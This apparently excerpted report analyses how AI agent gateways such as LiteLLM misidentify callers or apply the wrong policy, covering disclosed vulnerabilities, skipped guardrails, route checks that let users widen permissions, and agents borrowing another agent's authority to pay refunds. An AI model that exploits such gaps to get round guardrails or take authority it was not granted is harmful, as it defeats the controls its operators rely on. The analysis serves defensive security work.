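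LiteLLM fixed the flaw in version 1.84.0, and NVD published it on 8 July 2026 with a severity score of 8.8. On 2 September, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added a LiteLLM flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit, as eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) reported. CISA's alert, reproduced in viry.cz's *CVE-2026-59822*, confirms that it was the same flaw. CISA needs evidence of attacks to list a flaw, but it doesn't need to know how many there were or whether the attackers got anything.

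The second fault involved LiteLLM's *master key*, the secret that identifies its holder as the gateway's administrator. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3478* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, warns that LiteLLM could treat callers as administrators if nobody had configured a master key. This may have been convenient for a developer trying out the gateway alone on a laptop, but on a server shared by ten departments, it lets any department act as administrator for all ten.

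The advisory mentions the missing master key only in passing and is mainly about guardrails that customers write themselves as small Python programs. LiteLLM's function for testing these programs checked the code and ran it in a sandbox. The functions that put a guardrail into live use didn't have the same protections, so an administrator could install code that ran inside the gateway with access to its secrets. Without a master key, other callers could do the same, including the agents that the guardrails were supposed to restrain.

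The advisory rates the flaw's severity at only 2.1 out of 10. The score assumes the attacker already has high privileges, and someone who already runs the gateway gains little by running code on it. That assumption is reasonable for most installations, but it is false where the master key is missing, so the score is far too low for the installations in most danger. LiteLLM fixed the flaw in version 1.82.0 and advised anyone who couldn't upgrade to make sure a master key was set.

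Dholakia and Jaffer report a related fault in which the command for changing the gateway's configuration did not check the caller's role, even though the gateway had identified the caller. Anyone with a valid key, not just an administrator, could change settings for everybody and might then take over an administrator's account.

### Credentials in the log

The log is the only shared part that people routinely read, and its readers are often not authorized to use the agents' credentials. In March 2026 LiteLLM found that its software had been writing some of those credentials to the log.

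The problem began when some guardrails that customers had written themselves returned the entire request they had examined, including the headers, where a caller puts its key. A guardrail only needs to return a short result, such as "passed" or "contains a card number", but LiteLLM logged whatever it returned. According to LiteLLM's *Incident Report* (2026), LiteLLM kept the headers for use during the call and didn't intend to log them, but the code that prepared guardrail results for logging didn't remove them.

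The keys went to the spending log in LiteLLM's dashboard, which administrators can see, and to the *traces*, detailed timings that engineers use to find out why a request was slow or failed. Anyone with access to the company's monitoring system could read the traces, and that is often more people than run the gateway.

LiteLLM points out that the bug did not let callers bypass authentication or reach other tenants directly. An exposed key could still allow this indirectly. If an engineer finds the finance agent's key in a trace, and the key is a bearer token, the engineer can call the gateway as the finance agent. The gateway will work as designed but wrongly identify the caller as the finance agent, apply the finance rules and log the finance agent's name. A key-bound token would be much less useful to the engineer.

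LiteLLM dates the report to 18 March and lists the duration as "unknown". It fixed the bug in version 1.82.3 and advised customers with guardrails of this kind to check whether they still had the affected logs and to replace any credentials that might be in them. Replacing a key prevents further use of the old one but doesn't help the customer find out whether somebody used it earlier, because those requests look just like the agent's own.

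Dholakia and Jaffer disclosed a similar leak in April, this time of passwords. A service can store a hash of each password instead of the password itself, so that a thief who reads the database still can't log in. LiteLLM stored some passwords as plain text and hashed the rest, but several of its functions sent a user's hash to any other user with a valid key. The login page also accepted the hash in place of the password, so one user could log in as another without learning the password. LiteLLM has since stopped sending out the hashes and switched to a stronger hashing method.

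### The previous caller's answer

On 20 March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of other people's conversations in their own chat history. The fault had nothing to do with the language model. OpenAI explained its cause in detail, and it provides a useful contrast to LiteLLM's cache fault.

ChatGPT kept information about its users in a cache, on separate machines. The servers talked to those machines over a pool of open connections, which requests used in turn. Each connection worked like two queues, one for questions and one for answers. A server put a question into one queue, took the next answer from the other, and returned the connection to the pool. As OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* explains, this went wrong when a server cancelled a request at the wrong moment:

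1. A server sends a question about Anna over one of the connections.
2. The server cancels Anna's request before it has collected the answer, and the connection goes back to the pool.
3. The answer about Anna arrives and waits in the queue.
4. Ben's request gets the same connection. The server asks about Ben, takes the first answer in the queue, and receives Anna's data.

Usually the waiting answer was not the type of data the server had requested, so the server reported an error and Ben had to try again. But when the type happened to match, the server did not detect the mistake and showed Anna's data to Ben.

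Unlike LiteLLM's cache, which used a bad label, ChatGPT's cache had correct labels and looked up the right entry, but the answer then went to the wrong request. Better labels would not have prevented this. The bug was in redis-py, an open-source library that OpenAI used for its connections, so a programmer who read only ChatGPT's own code might not have found it.

The bug did little harm as long as servers rarely cancelled requests. At 1 a.m. Pacific time on 20 March, OpenAI made a change that caused a surge of cancellations. The company took ChatGPT offline later that day. In the nine hours after the change, the bug may have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active. The details included names, email addresses and the last four digits of card numbers, but not full card numbers.

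OpenAI believes far fewer people had their details shown to a stranger. The stranger could have seen them only by opening a confirmation email sent to the wrong address or by visiting the subscription page during those hours. OpenAI also thinks a few such emails may have been sent to the wrong address before 20 March, though it hasn't confirmed any.

As one remedy, OpenAI added a check that cached data belongs to the user who requested it. This catches a mix-up regardless of its cause. A similar check in LiteLLM, comparing the user named in the token with the user named in the cached record, would have protected honest callers from each other, but it would not have stopped a forger, who could put the victim's name in a fake token and pass the check.

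### Asana's connection for AI tools

Asana sells software that companies use to plan projects. On 1 May 2025 it released a server that let AI assistants read and change a customer's projects through the Model Context Protocol. On 4 June it discovered that the server could show one customer's information to another customer's users, and took the server offline.

Asana confirmed this in a quarterly report to investors and attributed it to a flaw in how it had built the feature. In a notice to customers, quoted by the security company UpGuard (2025), Asana described a bug in its code and ruled out a hack. It promised customers a fuller report on request, but its public statements don't specify whether the fault was in a cache, a session store, a database query or somewhere else.

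Asana told the news site BleepingComputer that the bug affected about 1,000 customers, according to TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data*. That may be roughly the number of customers who used the feature at all, since UpGuard writes that Asana notified every customer with at least one user who had tried the new server. If so, the bug put nearly all of the feature's customers at risk, which is probably a better measure than the share of Asana's more than 130,000 paying customers affected (under 1%). But UpGuard found no sign that anybody had viewed another company's information, and what a user could see still depended on that user's permissions.

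Customers learned of the problem late. *Outage in Asana* (2025), from IsDown, a service that keeps copies of companies' status notices, shows that Asana at first described the server as "undergoing maintenance". Asana did not mention a bug until 16 June, when it also wrote to customers, and the server returned on 17 June. For the eleven days before 16 June, customers who saw the notice had no reason to check their own files for other companies' data.

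Asana asked customers to check what they had received through the server and to delete anything that wasn't theirs. Other customers' data is harder to find when an AI assistant received it, because the assistant may have blended a stranger's tasks with its own in a weekly summary that somebody then forwarded. A person who opened a stranger's project would probably notice the unfamiliar company name. TechRadar therefore suggested that customers check their AI-generated summaries as well as their logs.

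### A token from another tenant

In July 2025 the security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found a flaw that could have given him control of almost any organisation that used Microsoft's Entra ID, a login service that other programs use to check who somebody is. Each organisation is a separate tenant on the service, with its own users and administrators.

Microsoft's own services sometimes need to act for a user. Its email service, for example, may need to fetch something from another Microsoft service on an employee's behalf. According to Mollema's *One Token to rule them all*, the services did this with an undocumented credential called an *actor token*. Entra ID signed the actor token, which identified the tenant it came from. The email service then wrapped it in a second, unsigned token that specified the user to act for and the tenant to act in.

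Both tokens identified a tenant, but only the signed token could be trusted. An older Microsoft interface for managing tenants accepted the tenant in the unsigned token without checking that the two tenants matched. Mollema discovered this while experimenting in his own test tenants. He changed the tenant in the unsigned outer token and expected the interface to reject it. Instead, he got an error that the user didn't exist, which meant the interface had accepted the token and searched for the user in the other tenant. When given the identifier of a user who did exist there, it returned that tenant's data.

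The signature was genuine in this case, so checking it again would not have helped. The interface needed to compare two pieces of information it already had. The equivalent in a shared safety service would be a request that carries a valid certificate from the northern unit but has a field set to "south". The gateway would accept it because the certificate is valid.

An attacker could have impersonated an administrator and changed anything in the tenant, including who else was an administrator. Reading a tenant's directory this way left no record that the tenant could see. Changes usually left a log entry, but it combined the impersonated administrator's account name with the display name of Microsoft's email service. Anyone who didn't know that this combination was suspicious would have thought the administrator made the change. Mollema and two other researchers wrote a search for the combination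 that organisations could run on their own logs.

Mollema reported the flaw on 14 July, and Microsoft had a fix in place worldwide on 17 July. Microsoft published an entry in the public vulnerability list on 4 September. Two weeks later it raised the severity from 9.0 to 10.0, the maximum, because it had mistakenly marked the attack as difficult to carry out. Microsoft's *MSRC_CVE-2025-55241* (2025) states that nobody had exploited the flaw and that customers did not need to do anything. Mollema also reports that Microsoft's internal records showed no abuse. Customers cannot check this themselves, because they had no records of their own showing whether somebody had read their data.

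This matters for agents because a gateway often relies on a login service to identify callers. If the login service confuses two tenants, the gateway will apply the wrong tenant's rules, even if its own programmers labelled the cache carefully.

### One caller is not enough for a test

An ordinary test would have missed many of these faults. LiteLLM's 20-character label works with a single test user, because the only record in the cache is the right one. ChatGPT's connections work if nobody cancels a request, and Microsoft's interface works if the tester stays in one tenant. A gateway without a master key also works while the administrator is the only caller. To find these faults, a tester has to add a second caller and check how the first caller affects the second one's results.

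The faults were also hard to notice in use, because the service usually gave a normal-looking answer. ChatGPT's users got an error only when the mix-up produced the wrong type of data; otherwise they saw somebody else's details.

Several of these mix-ups came from code meant to save time or trouble. LiteLLM cached user details to avoid repeated lookups, and ChatGPT reused connections for much the same reason. LiteLLM's empty identity came from an attempt to make tools with their own logins work smoothly. Such code tends to look like routine infrastructure, and a reviewer with limited time will probably look first at the code that checks passwords.

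It is much harder to say how often any of this happens, because the public cases are a skewed sample. Veria Labs found the 20-character label while auditing the gateway for LiteLLM, which had hired it after a separate security incident in March 2026. The run of LiteLLM disclosures that spring therefore partly reflects how hard people were searching. Makers of closed gateways can fix the same mistakes without telling anybody. Microsoft says it published its own entry for transparency, since customers had nothing to install.

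Rewards for researchers skew the sample further. LiteLLM's bug bounty programme, as Dholakia and Jaffer announced it, pays up to $3,000 for a compromise of the software supply chain and up to $1,500 for access to protected data without a login. It doesn't yet pay for other kinds of fault, so a researcher who discovers that the gateway sometimes logs the northern unit's payments under the southern unit's name would earn nothing. A company affected by this fault may never notice it.

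There is less evidence of actual harm than the severity scores suggest. ChatGPT's users did see other people's conversation titles, and CISA has evidence that attackers used LiteLLM's empty identity. The notices about the 20-character label, the leaked keys, Asana's server and Entra ID establish only what could have happened. Nobody has published how many gateways had LiteLLM's JWT setting switched on, or how many requests they attributed to the wrong caller, so the rate of misattribution is unknown.

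## How the wrong policy comes to be applied

Policy confusion, in which a request gets the wrong rules or none, can occur even when the gateway identifies every caller correctly. Stronger authentication doesn't help in that case, because the gateway makes the mistake later, when it picks the rules.

### Policy selection as a function

That step works like a function with several inputs:

*rules = select(caller, principal, tool, data, time)*

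For the refund on the broken lamp, the inputs are the support agent, the customer service department, the refund tool, the customer's order and the time, ten o'clock on a Tuesday. The output is the rule "refunds up to $50". The gateway then checks the request against the rules it has selected. If it selects the finance rules by mistake, it will correctly find that the $30 refund is below the $10,000 limit, so testing the comparison will not reveal the mistake.

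"Time" has to include what the agent has already done. Eight $50 refunds can each be within the support agent's limit but total $400. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) argues that governing a fleet of agents can be reduced to one policy function, which a service evaluates before each action. It says access control, guardrails and human approval are insufficient because they cannot express a rule whose breach depends on earlier steps. This slightly overstates the problem, since an ordinary hourly allowance also depends on earlier steps.

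Some gateways have no separate step for selecting a policy. In Amazon's agent gateway, each rule specifies the caller, tool and gateway it applies to, along with any other conditions. One of Amazon's examples lets a user called "refund-agent" process refunds below $500. A wrong condition in such a rule has the same effect as a wrong entry in a table of policies.

### When no rule matches

When no rule matches an agent, what it may do depends on whether the rules grant or restrict actions. If they grant actions, the agent may do only what at least one matching rule allows, so without a match it may do nothing. Under restrictions, it may do anything that no matching rule blocks, so the lack of a match leaves it free to do anything.

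Amazon's system allows a request only if a policy permits it and no policy forbids it. An engine with no policies therefore denies everything, as AWS notes. LiteLLM's guardrails are restrictions, and the setting that makes one run on every request is off by default, according to LiteLLM. Fiddler's *LiteLLM Guardrails*, the manual for a commercial guardrail that plugs into LiteLLM, recommends turning this setting on because requests that don't name the guardrail otherwise bypass it.

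A misspelled guardrail name can also leave a request without rules. Before version 1.111.0, LiteLLM let administrators add a guardrail that didn't exist to a key or team. It now rejects unknown names when somebody adds them, but a key can still keep the name of a guardrail that somebody has since deleted.

Sometimes the rule exists but doesn't cover a new kind of data. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a ban on reading protected health information. In a typical policy engine, the policy's author has to list every type of record the ban covers, and a new type isn't covered until somebody adds it. Joshi and colleagues would write the ban once, for the whole class, and keep a separate map of which types belong to the class. The map would list pediatric oncology records as a kind of health record, and health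 records as protected. Somebody still has to add each new type to the map, but every rule that mentions the class then covers it.

The gateway also gets no answer when a guardrail fails. If Fiddler's detector fails or takes too long, Fiddler lets the request through by default. LiteLLM can't detect this because Fiddler still returns a success code. A different setting applies when LiteLLM can't reach Fiddler at all, and it blocks the request by default. An administrator who looked only at the second setting would wrongly conclude that every failure blocks the request.

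Letting requests through when a guardrail fails can be a deliberate choice. LiteLLM's *[Preview] v1.83.3.rc.1* introduced an option to log the failure and carry on, for cases where availability matters more than enforcement. Joshi and colleagues' prototype refuses a request on any timeout, error or missing rule. This is safer, but a broken policy engine then stops every agent in the company.

A middle course is to fall back on a strict policy instead of refusing outright. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* explains that ChatGPT users get the safer experience when OpenAI isn't confident about their age. Some adults will get teenagers' restrictions as a result. At the retailer, an agent that no rule mentions could still read the public catalogue but not make payments.

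### When two rules match

Suppose the retailer has a general rule that no agent may pay suppliers abroad, and a finance rule that the finance agent may pay any approved supplier if a manager agrees. An approved supplier in Norway sends an invoice for $3,000. Both rules match, and the outcome depends on how the gateway settles the conflict:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| A prohibition beats a permission | Refuse |
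| A permission beats a prohibition | Hold for a manager |
| The more specific rule wins | Hold for a manager |
| The first rule in the file wins | Depends on which one an administrator typed first |

*From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) describes another method, in which software picks the policy whose text is closest in meaning to the request. This adds chance to a decision that should come out the same every time. Two invoices for the same goods could fall under different policies because one clerk wrote "payment" and another wrote "transfer".

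Joshi and colleagues object to settling conflicts by rule order or priority numbers, because neither shows why one rule should win. They prefer explicit rules about rules. In their example, a company forbids agents to export regulated data but makes an exception for an agent with a credential from the compliance office. A further rule states that the exception outranks the ban. An auditor can read that rule and ask who wrote it, which is harder to do with a priority number. The prototype only simulates the credential check, so it demonstrates the logic but not the security.

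According to LiteLLM, policies run from the broadest attachment to the narrowest, but any policy given a priority number by an administrator runs before all those without one. The order can decide whether a guardrail that blocks a message or one that masks part of it takes effect. According to LiteLLM's guardrail documentation, editing a guardrail "no longer reorders guardrail execution". Before this correction, an administrator who only reworded a guardrail's description could have changed which of the two guardrails took effect.

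The same documentation is hard to follow on what happens when policies conflict. It describes matching policies as additive, meaning that each one contributes its guardrails. In one of its examples, a general policy gives everyone a check for prompt injection and a filter that masks personal data, and a second policy removes the filter for an internal testing team. According to the documentation, the team loses the filter, but if policies were purely additive, the team would keep it, because the general policy still applies to them. LiteLLM has a test page where administrators can check which guardrails a given team or key would get.

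DeltaLLM, another gateway, makes the choice explicit. A team or key can either inherit the list of guardrails from the level above and adjust it, or override it, which replaces the whole list. A team that lists only an audit logger and chooses "override" loses the company-wide check for personal data. An administrator who moves the same list of guardrails from one gateway to the other could therefore end up with different protection.

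### When the caller helps to choose

LiteLLM lets callers choose guardrails for each request. This is harmless as long as the caller can only make the rules stricter. If an administrator has set a guardrail to always run, it runs even when the caller names a different one or sends an empty list. In the paid version, an administrator can also stop a team from switching guardrails on or off.

Another paid option, which is weaker, picks a guardrail's mode from the User-Agent header, where the calling program identifies itself. In LiteLLM's example, a guardrail normally checks requests before they reach the model, but for Claude's command-line tool it only masks the logs. No credential verifies the identity given in the header, so it is suitable for tuning convenience features but not for deciding whether a safety check can block requests.

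A more serious fault let callers widen their own permissions through a field meant to narrow them. Each LiteLLM key can have a list of *routes*, the addresses of the commands that the key may use. A developer might give a key only the route for calling models, so that anyone who stole it could only call models. The owner's role also limits which routes are available, so a key should reach only the routes that both its list and the owner's role allow.

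Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* explains why this didn't happen. LiteLLM made two checks. The first accepted a route if the owner's role permitted it, and otherwise fell back on the key's own list. The second required the route to be on the key's list, if there was one. Call the routes that the role permits *R* and the routes on the list *L*. The intended result was *R* ∩ *L*, the routes in both. The two checks together gave

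(*R* ∪ *L*) ∩ *L* = *L*

because every route on the list is automatically in "*R* or *L*". The role has dropped out, and the list alone decides. LiteLLM also stored the list that a user wrote for a new key without comparing it with the user's role, so an ordinary user could create a key for administrators' commands.

The gateway had correctly identified the user and their role, so NVD's *CVE-2026-47101 Detail* classifies the fault as incorrect authorization, with a severity of 8.7 out of 10. Obsidian reported it in February 2026. LiteLLM first stopped ordinary users from setting the field, but several commands could write to it, and the complete fix took three code changes. The fix came out in version 1.83.14, which Obsidian dates to 25 April and GitHub to 2 May, according to The Hacker News. Obsidian demonstrated an attack that combined this fault with two others, but didn't report seeing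 one in the wild.

Obsidian attributes the problem to an assumption, repeated throughout the code, that an earlier step had already done the checking. It recommends that each sensitive command recheck the caller's role, which would have contained the damage here even with the faulty route check in place.

### Old versions

A gateway can choose the right policy but apply an outdated version of it. OpenAI's *Reduce sensitive content in ChatGPT* warns that changes to this safety setting may not take effect immediately, and that existing conversations sometimes keep their previous behaviour. In November 2025, the Family Online Safety Institute tested ChatGPT's parental controls with a simulated teenager's account and found that enforcement was delayed. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*, which reports the test, cautions that the test predates the current product.

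Agents are more exposed to this than chat users because an agent may work for hours in one session. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes systems that set an agent's permissions at the start of a session and never revisit them. Joshi and colleagues report that security agencies in the US and allied countries recommend evaluating the policy at every call. The added delay is a weak reason not to, since decisions took less than 10 milliseconds in early measurements by Joshi and colleagues, and Muruaga's checks took at most 0.24 milliseconds in 99% of cases on an idle machine.

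Checking an agent's permissions at every call does not settle whether they must hold when an action is approved or when it takes effect. Suppose a manager approves an $8,000 payment at 11:50, the retailer lowers the finance agent's limit from $10,000 to $5,000 at noon, and the payment leaves the queue at 12:10. The approval was valid when given. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of the field, tie authorization to the conditions under which an action takes effect, so on their view the gateway should check again at 12:10 and stop the payment. If the payment had already reached the bank, changing the agent's permissions would not cancel it, and the retailer would have to ask the bank to do so.

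An investigator needs a record to find out later which policy version applied. The prototype by Joshi and colleagues logs a fingerprint of the full set of policy files with each decision, so even a one-word edit is visible.

Sometimes the policy is current but its description of a tool is out of date. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a tool that starts forwarding data to an outside service while its name and arguments stay the same. A rule that allows the tool still matches, although whoever wrote the rule approved the tool's earlier behavior.

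### When the request takes another path

Anderson's reference monitor had to run every time. The retailer's gateway may well run every time even when one of its rules doesn't. LiteLLM provides a small, well-documented example. An administrator can attach a guardrail to a particular model, perhaps because the model runs on another company's computers. The model's reply can be streamed, so that the words appear as the model produces them, or it can arrive all at once.

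LiteLLM ran only the guardrails on each request's list, and a separate step had to copy the model's guardrails onto that list. *fix(proxy): model-level guardrails not executing for non-streaming post_call* (michelligabriele, 2026) reports that LiteLLM called this step when checking streamed replies but not when checking complete ones. For complete replies, the model's guardrails were therefore missing from the list, and LiteLLM skipped them without an error.

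The administrator's settings were correct, and the guardrail worked whenever somebody tested it with a streamed reply or named it in the request. LiteLLM merged the fix, five lines of code and ten tests, on 18 March 2026. An earlier fix for the same complaint had covered only the checks that run before the model receives a request.

Similar faults keep appearing because a gateway has many paths and somebody has to connect each rule to each path. LiteLLM's *v1.82.0* lists a fix for guardrails that did not run in some realtime sessions, which carry live audio among other things. *v1.88.3* fixed the reverse problem, in which guardrails attached to a model ran their first check more than once. Missing a check is worse than repeating one, which mostly wastes time, and is much harder to spot because the reply looks normal.

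The documentation for Fiddler's guardrail describes gaps of this kind. The guardrail reads the text that LiteLLM passes on, but some gateways don't pass on tool call results, so a password in a file that an agent has just opened may never reach it. By default, the guardrail also stops reading ordinary messages after 50,000 characters and lets the rest through unscanned.

### The $400 payment

With several agents, the gateway may have two correct policies to choose from. Suppose a customer complains to the support agent, which concludes that a $400 refund is fair. This is over its $50 limit, so it asks the finance agent to pay. The finance agent may pay up to $10,000 with a human's approval. Both agents use their own keys, and nobody is attacking either of them. The table also includes a $30 refund for comparison.

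| Policy the gateway applies | $30 refund | $400 refund |
|---|---|---|
| The caller's (support) | Pay | Refuse |
| The receiver's (finance) | Hold for approval | Hold for approval |
| Whichever gives the looser result | Pay | Hold for approval |
| The looser of each term ($10,000, no approval) | Pay | Pay |
| The stricter of the two | Hold for approval | Refuse |

"The looser of the two" is ambiguous because the finance policy is looser about amounts and the support policy is looser about approval. A gateway that merges them by taking the looser value for each term creates a policy that neither agent had, and pays $400 without anyone's approval.

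A gateway will probably apply the receiver's policy. The payment call arrives with the finance agent's key and needn't mention the support agent. The manager approving it sees a request from finance and may not realise that it began as a complaint in a chat window. In effect, the support agent has used the finance agent's authority. *MasDrift* (2026), a benchmark for systems in which one agent passes work to others, describes the general problem: the goal is passed on at every handoff, while the limits on it weaken and finally disappear. Here, the finance agent receives the request to refund the customer $400 but not the support agent's $50 limit.

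Applying only the caller's policy is no better. It gives the right answer for $400, but suppose the finance agent asks the coding agent to make a $2,000 payment. Under the caller's policy, the coding agent could pay with a manager's approval, although the retailer never wanted it to make any payments.

The stricter policy avoids both problems. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) reaches much the same position from general principles. It argues that authority must not build up along a chain of agents, and that the initiator's permission is necessary but not sufficient for an action further down the chain. Both ends of the chain have to permit the payment, so the $400 refund fails.

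### Escalation

The obvious objection to the strictest rule is that the support agent gains nothing by passing a refund to the finance agent. Companies have senior staff so that junior staff can pass on cases that are too big for them. If the lowest limit in the chain always applies, the customer with a fair claim to $400 gets nothing, and staff will probably respond by raising the support agent's limit for every refund.

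Muruaga's *Bounded Agents* offers some evidence that handing down the stricter limit makes agents less useful. Its system passes limits from one agent to the next and compares each request with what has already happened in the session. In 949 tests that paired a task with a planted malicious instruction, usefulness was 8.6 percentage points lower in one setting and 13.9 points lower in another. Those figures measure six checks together, so they don't isolate the effect of handing down the stricter limit, but they suggest that it isn't negligible.

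Escalation should be a separate request with its own authorization. Zhou and Zhang distinguish between making a choice within a grant and expanding the grant. An agent can use many kinds of information to make a choice within its grant, such as a directory that lists the right recipient. An expansion needs approval from somebody with the authority to give it, so even a plain "yes" from any other source does not authorize it.

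At the retailer, the support agent would submit an escalation giving the customer, order, amount and reason, and noting that $400 exceeds its own limit. The gateway would send it to a person authorized to approve larger refunds. If that person agrees, the finance agent may make this one payment. The two routes may look alike because the receiver's policy also requires a manager's approval, but here the manager decides whether to make an exception for the support agent rather than whether a payment from finance looks normal. For larger sums, the retailer could require several people to agree, which *Overlaying Governance* (2026) calls group delegation.

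The approval then has to reach the payment tool intact. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice. The system records this correctly but issues a credential that permits "sending mail" in general, so the mail service accepts it as valid and would deliver anything to anyone. Zhou and Zhang require that the credentials and checks allow in practice only what the approved policy allows. If the $400 approval turned into a general permission for the finance agent to pay refunds, it would fail that condition.

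Frequent escalations would wear out the people who approve them. Zhou and Zhang suggest reusing an approval while its conditions still hold, and grouping related requests. For example, a manager could approve refunds of up to $400 for every order on one delayed lorry. The gateway would then have to keep one running total for both support copies and reserve money from the approved amount before each payment. Otherwise the German and French copies could each spend the whole amount.

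### When other people read the answer

The stricter policy also makes sense for information. *EAIR* (2026) describes a test in which an office assistant can search only a public directory and has to ask a specialist agent for anything else. The specialist retrieves a person's full record from human resources, finance or security and replies in ordinary prose. The requester never asks for private data and is entitled only to the public fields. The test places unique marker strings in four fields of each record to make leaks easy to detect. It also varies whether the requester's identity and permissions are passed along with the question, because a specialist that doesn't receive them can't determine which fields to leave out.

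A gateway that knows who made a request can still apply the wrong rule when a group will read the answer. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) gives the example of a chief financial officer whose agent answers questions in a chat channel. The officer is allowed to see salary data, so the agent is allowed to fetch it. But everyone in the channel can read the agent's answer, including people who aren't allowed to see salaries. The OAuth protocol handles one user at a time and has no standard way to limit an agent to data that everyone in the channel is allowed to see.

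Here the selection function has no input for who will read the output. *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience* (Kolhe, 2026) proposes finding the overlap of all readers' permissions before the agent fetches anything. If the officer may see salaries, budgets and the staff handbook, and an analyst may see only budgets and the handbook, the agent should use only the budgets and the handbook. The salary figures never reach the model, so no filter has to remove them afterwards. But the overlap can only shrink as people join. If an outside contractor joins the channel, perhaps only the handbook is left, and the officer may stop using the agent there.

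Kolhe works for Okta, which sells this kind of access control, and supports the argument with four serious vulnerabilities from 2025 that don't fit it very well. The ServiceNow flaw was a case of false identity, and in the other three, attackers used hidden instructions or links to send data to an outside address. None involved an agent honestly answering a question in front of people who shouldn't see the answer. That case is only a thought experiment in these sources, though it is plausible and would rarely be reported publicly.

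Microsoft has built a less restrictive version into its Copilot assistant for group chats. According to Microsoft, everyone sees the full answer if it comes from the web or if all members have access to the sources. Otherwise, only the person who asked sees a preview, which they can share with the group or reject. If they reject it, the others learn only that Copilot couldn't share a response.

This keeps the assistant useful in large groups and treats sharing as a separate decision, much like an escalation. However, it leaves that decision to the person who asked, and for Zhou and Zhang, permission to read a document doesn't include permission to pass it on. For example, a financial officer may be entitled to tell colleagues about salaries, while an office assistant who has access to the files for payroll work may not be.

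Even Microsoft's rule would be difficult to apply at a company's own gateway, because the chat software holds the list of members and the gateway receives only a request from an agent. The list can also change after the check. If the channel shows its history to new members, someone who joins on Friday can read an answer that the gateway approved for Monday's members.

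## The confused deputy and the safety service

A finance agent that pays a $400 refund at the support agent's request uses its own authority on behalf of a caller that lacks that authority. A gateway can do the same for every agent it serves. Security researchers call a program that does this a *confused deputy*, after a case from the 1970s.

### The compiler that overwrote the bills

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes events from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine instructions. They could also name a file where the compiler would write debugging output, which helps programmers find mistakes.

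Tymshare wanted to know which features of the programming language people used, so its programmers made the compiler write statistics to a file called STAT in the compiler's own directory, SYSX. To allow this, Tymshare gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in that directory.

The company's billing records were in the same directory, in a file called BILL. A customer learned the name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. When the compiler tried to open BILL for writing, the operating system allowed it because the compiler had its license. The debugging output then overwrote the billing records.

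The obvious patches all fail. The compiler could refuse to write to any directory but the customer's own, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write debugging output to SYSX, but some people had a right to put files there, and the name SYSX didn't exist when the programmers wrote that part of the compiler. It could refuse to write to any file named BILL, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and somebody would have to change the compiler whenever the company added another.

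Hardy points out that the code for debugging output was correct when the programmers wrote it. It became wrong when Tymshare granted the license, which had nothing to do with debugging. To notice the problem, somebody would have had to examine every place where the compiler wrote a file. A gateway can go wrong in the same way. If the retailer's gateway has only forwarded calls to language models, and an administrator then adds the key to the payment system, unchanged code may become dangerous.

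Tymshare next tried a command that let a program "switch hats", or choose which of its authorities to use for an operation. This would have let the compiler open the debugging file with only the customer's rights, so the request for BILL would have failed. But some programs needed more than two hats, and some kinds of authority had nothing to do with files. The rule for opening a file eventually contained fourteen "ands" and "ors". Hardy came to prefer capabilities, which are references that both name a file and carry the right to use it.

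### Ambient authority

*Ambient authority* is authority that a program exercises just by naming a target, because of its identity or where it runs. The compiler only had to name BILL, and the operating system supplied the permission. Most computers still work this way. A program you start can usually delete any of your files by naming it, even if the file has nothing to do with the program's task.

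Hardy's argument can be set out as three premises and a conclusion:

1. The program holds authority from more than one source.
2. A request names a target without carrying authority over it.
3. The program acts on the request without tracking which authority it is using.
4. A caller can therefore obtain effects that it has no right to.

*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) formally defines a confused deputy as a case where a user lacks a privilege that a deputy has, the user sends the deputy a request, and the deputy exercises the privilege as a result.

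This definition is too broad. Every customer who ran the compiler caused it to write to STAT, a file the customer had no right to change. That meets all four conditions, but Tymshare wanted this to happen. The same is true of any service that does something useful for people who aren't allowed to do it themselves.

A better version comes from a mailing-list discussion that Karp (2019) began with *Testing for a confused deputy vulnerability*. William Leslie adds there that the caller must have chosen the target, and that the service must not have been meant to give callers limited access to that target. Software generally can't check what somebody meant, but a gateway is better placed than most programs because its policies are a written record of what each agent is supposed to do.

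### A gateway that holds everyone's credentials

The retailer's gateway has authority from several sources. It holds the key to the payment system, keys for the model providers and a password for its own log database. Each request also comes from an agent with its own permissions. The compiler had to keep two authorities apart, while a gateway for a large company may have hundreds.

Requests to the gateway also name targets without carrying authority over them. A tool call contains an order number, account number or file name as ordinary text, so the text "order 7731" doesn't show whether the support agent may refund that order.

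The Model Context Protocol (2026) release of 28 July makes such names more common because it removed sessions. A server that needs to remember something between calls, such as a shopping cart, can now give the agent a *handle*, a short identifier that the agent sends back as an ordinary argument. The protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that somebody who obtains or guesses another user's handle could reach that user's data. It forbids servers to treat possession of a handle as proof of identity, and recommends storing the data under the handle and the user's verified ID together.

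The gateway's design determines whether it tracks which authority it is using. The compiler could not check whether the customer was allowed to write to BILL, but a gateway can compare the caller's policy with the details of the request before it uses the payment key. If it does this for every request, this premise is false and the argument fails.

Software for building agents often leaves this comparison out. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, audited LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex and Stripe's toolkit for agents that handle payments. All three let developers choose which tools an agent can use, but by default none checks whether a particular call, with its amount and account number, is permitted. In a demonstration with a simulated merchant, LangChain carried out a call that redirected the merchant's payouts to an attacker's account.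 Developers can add their own checks, and Mellafe Zuvic didn't test any live service, so the audit doesn't show how many companies run agents without them.

The July release also puts the tool's name in a header, so a gateway can authorize a call without reading the whole message. A gateway that relied on the header alone would not check the amount, so the support agent could do anything the payment key permits.

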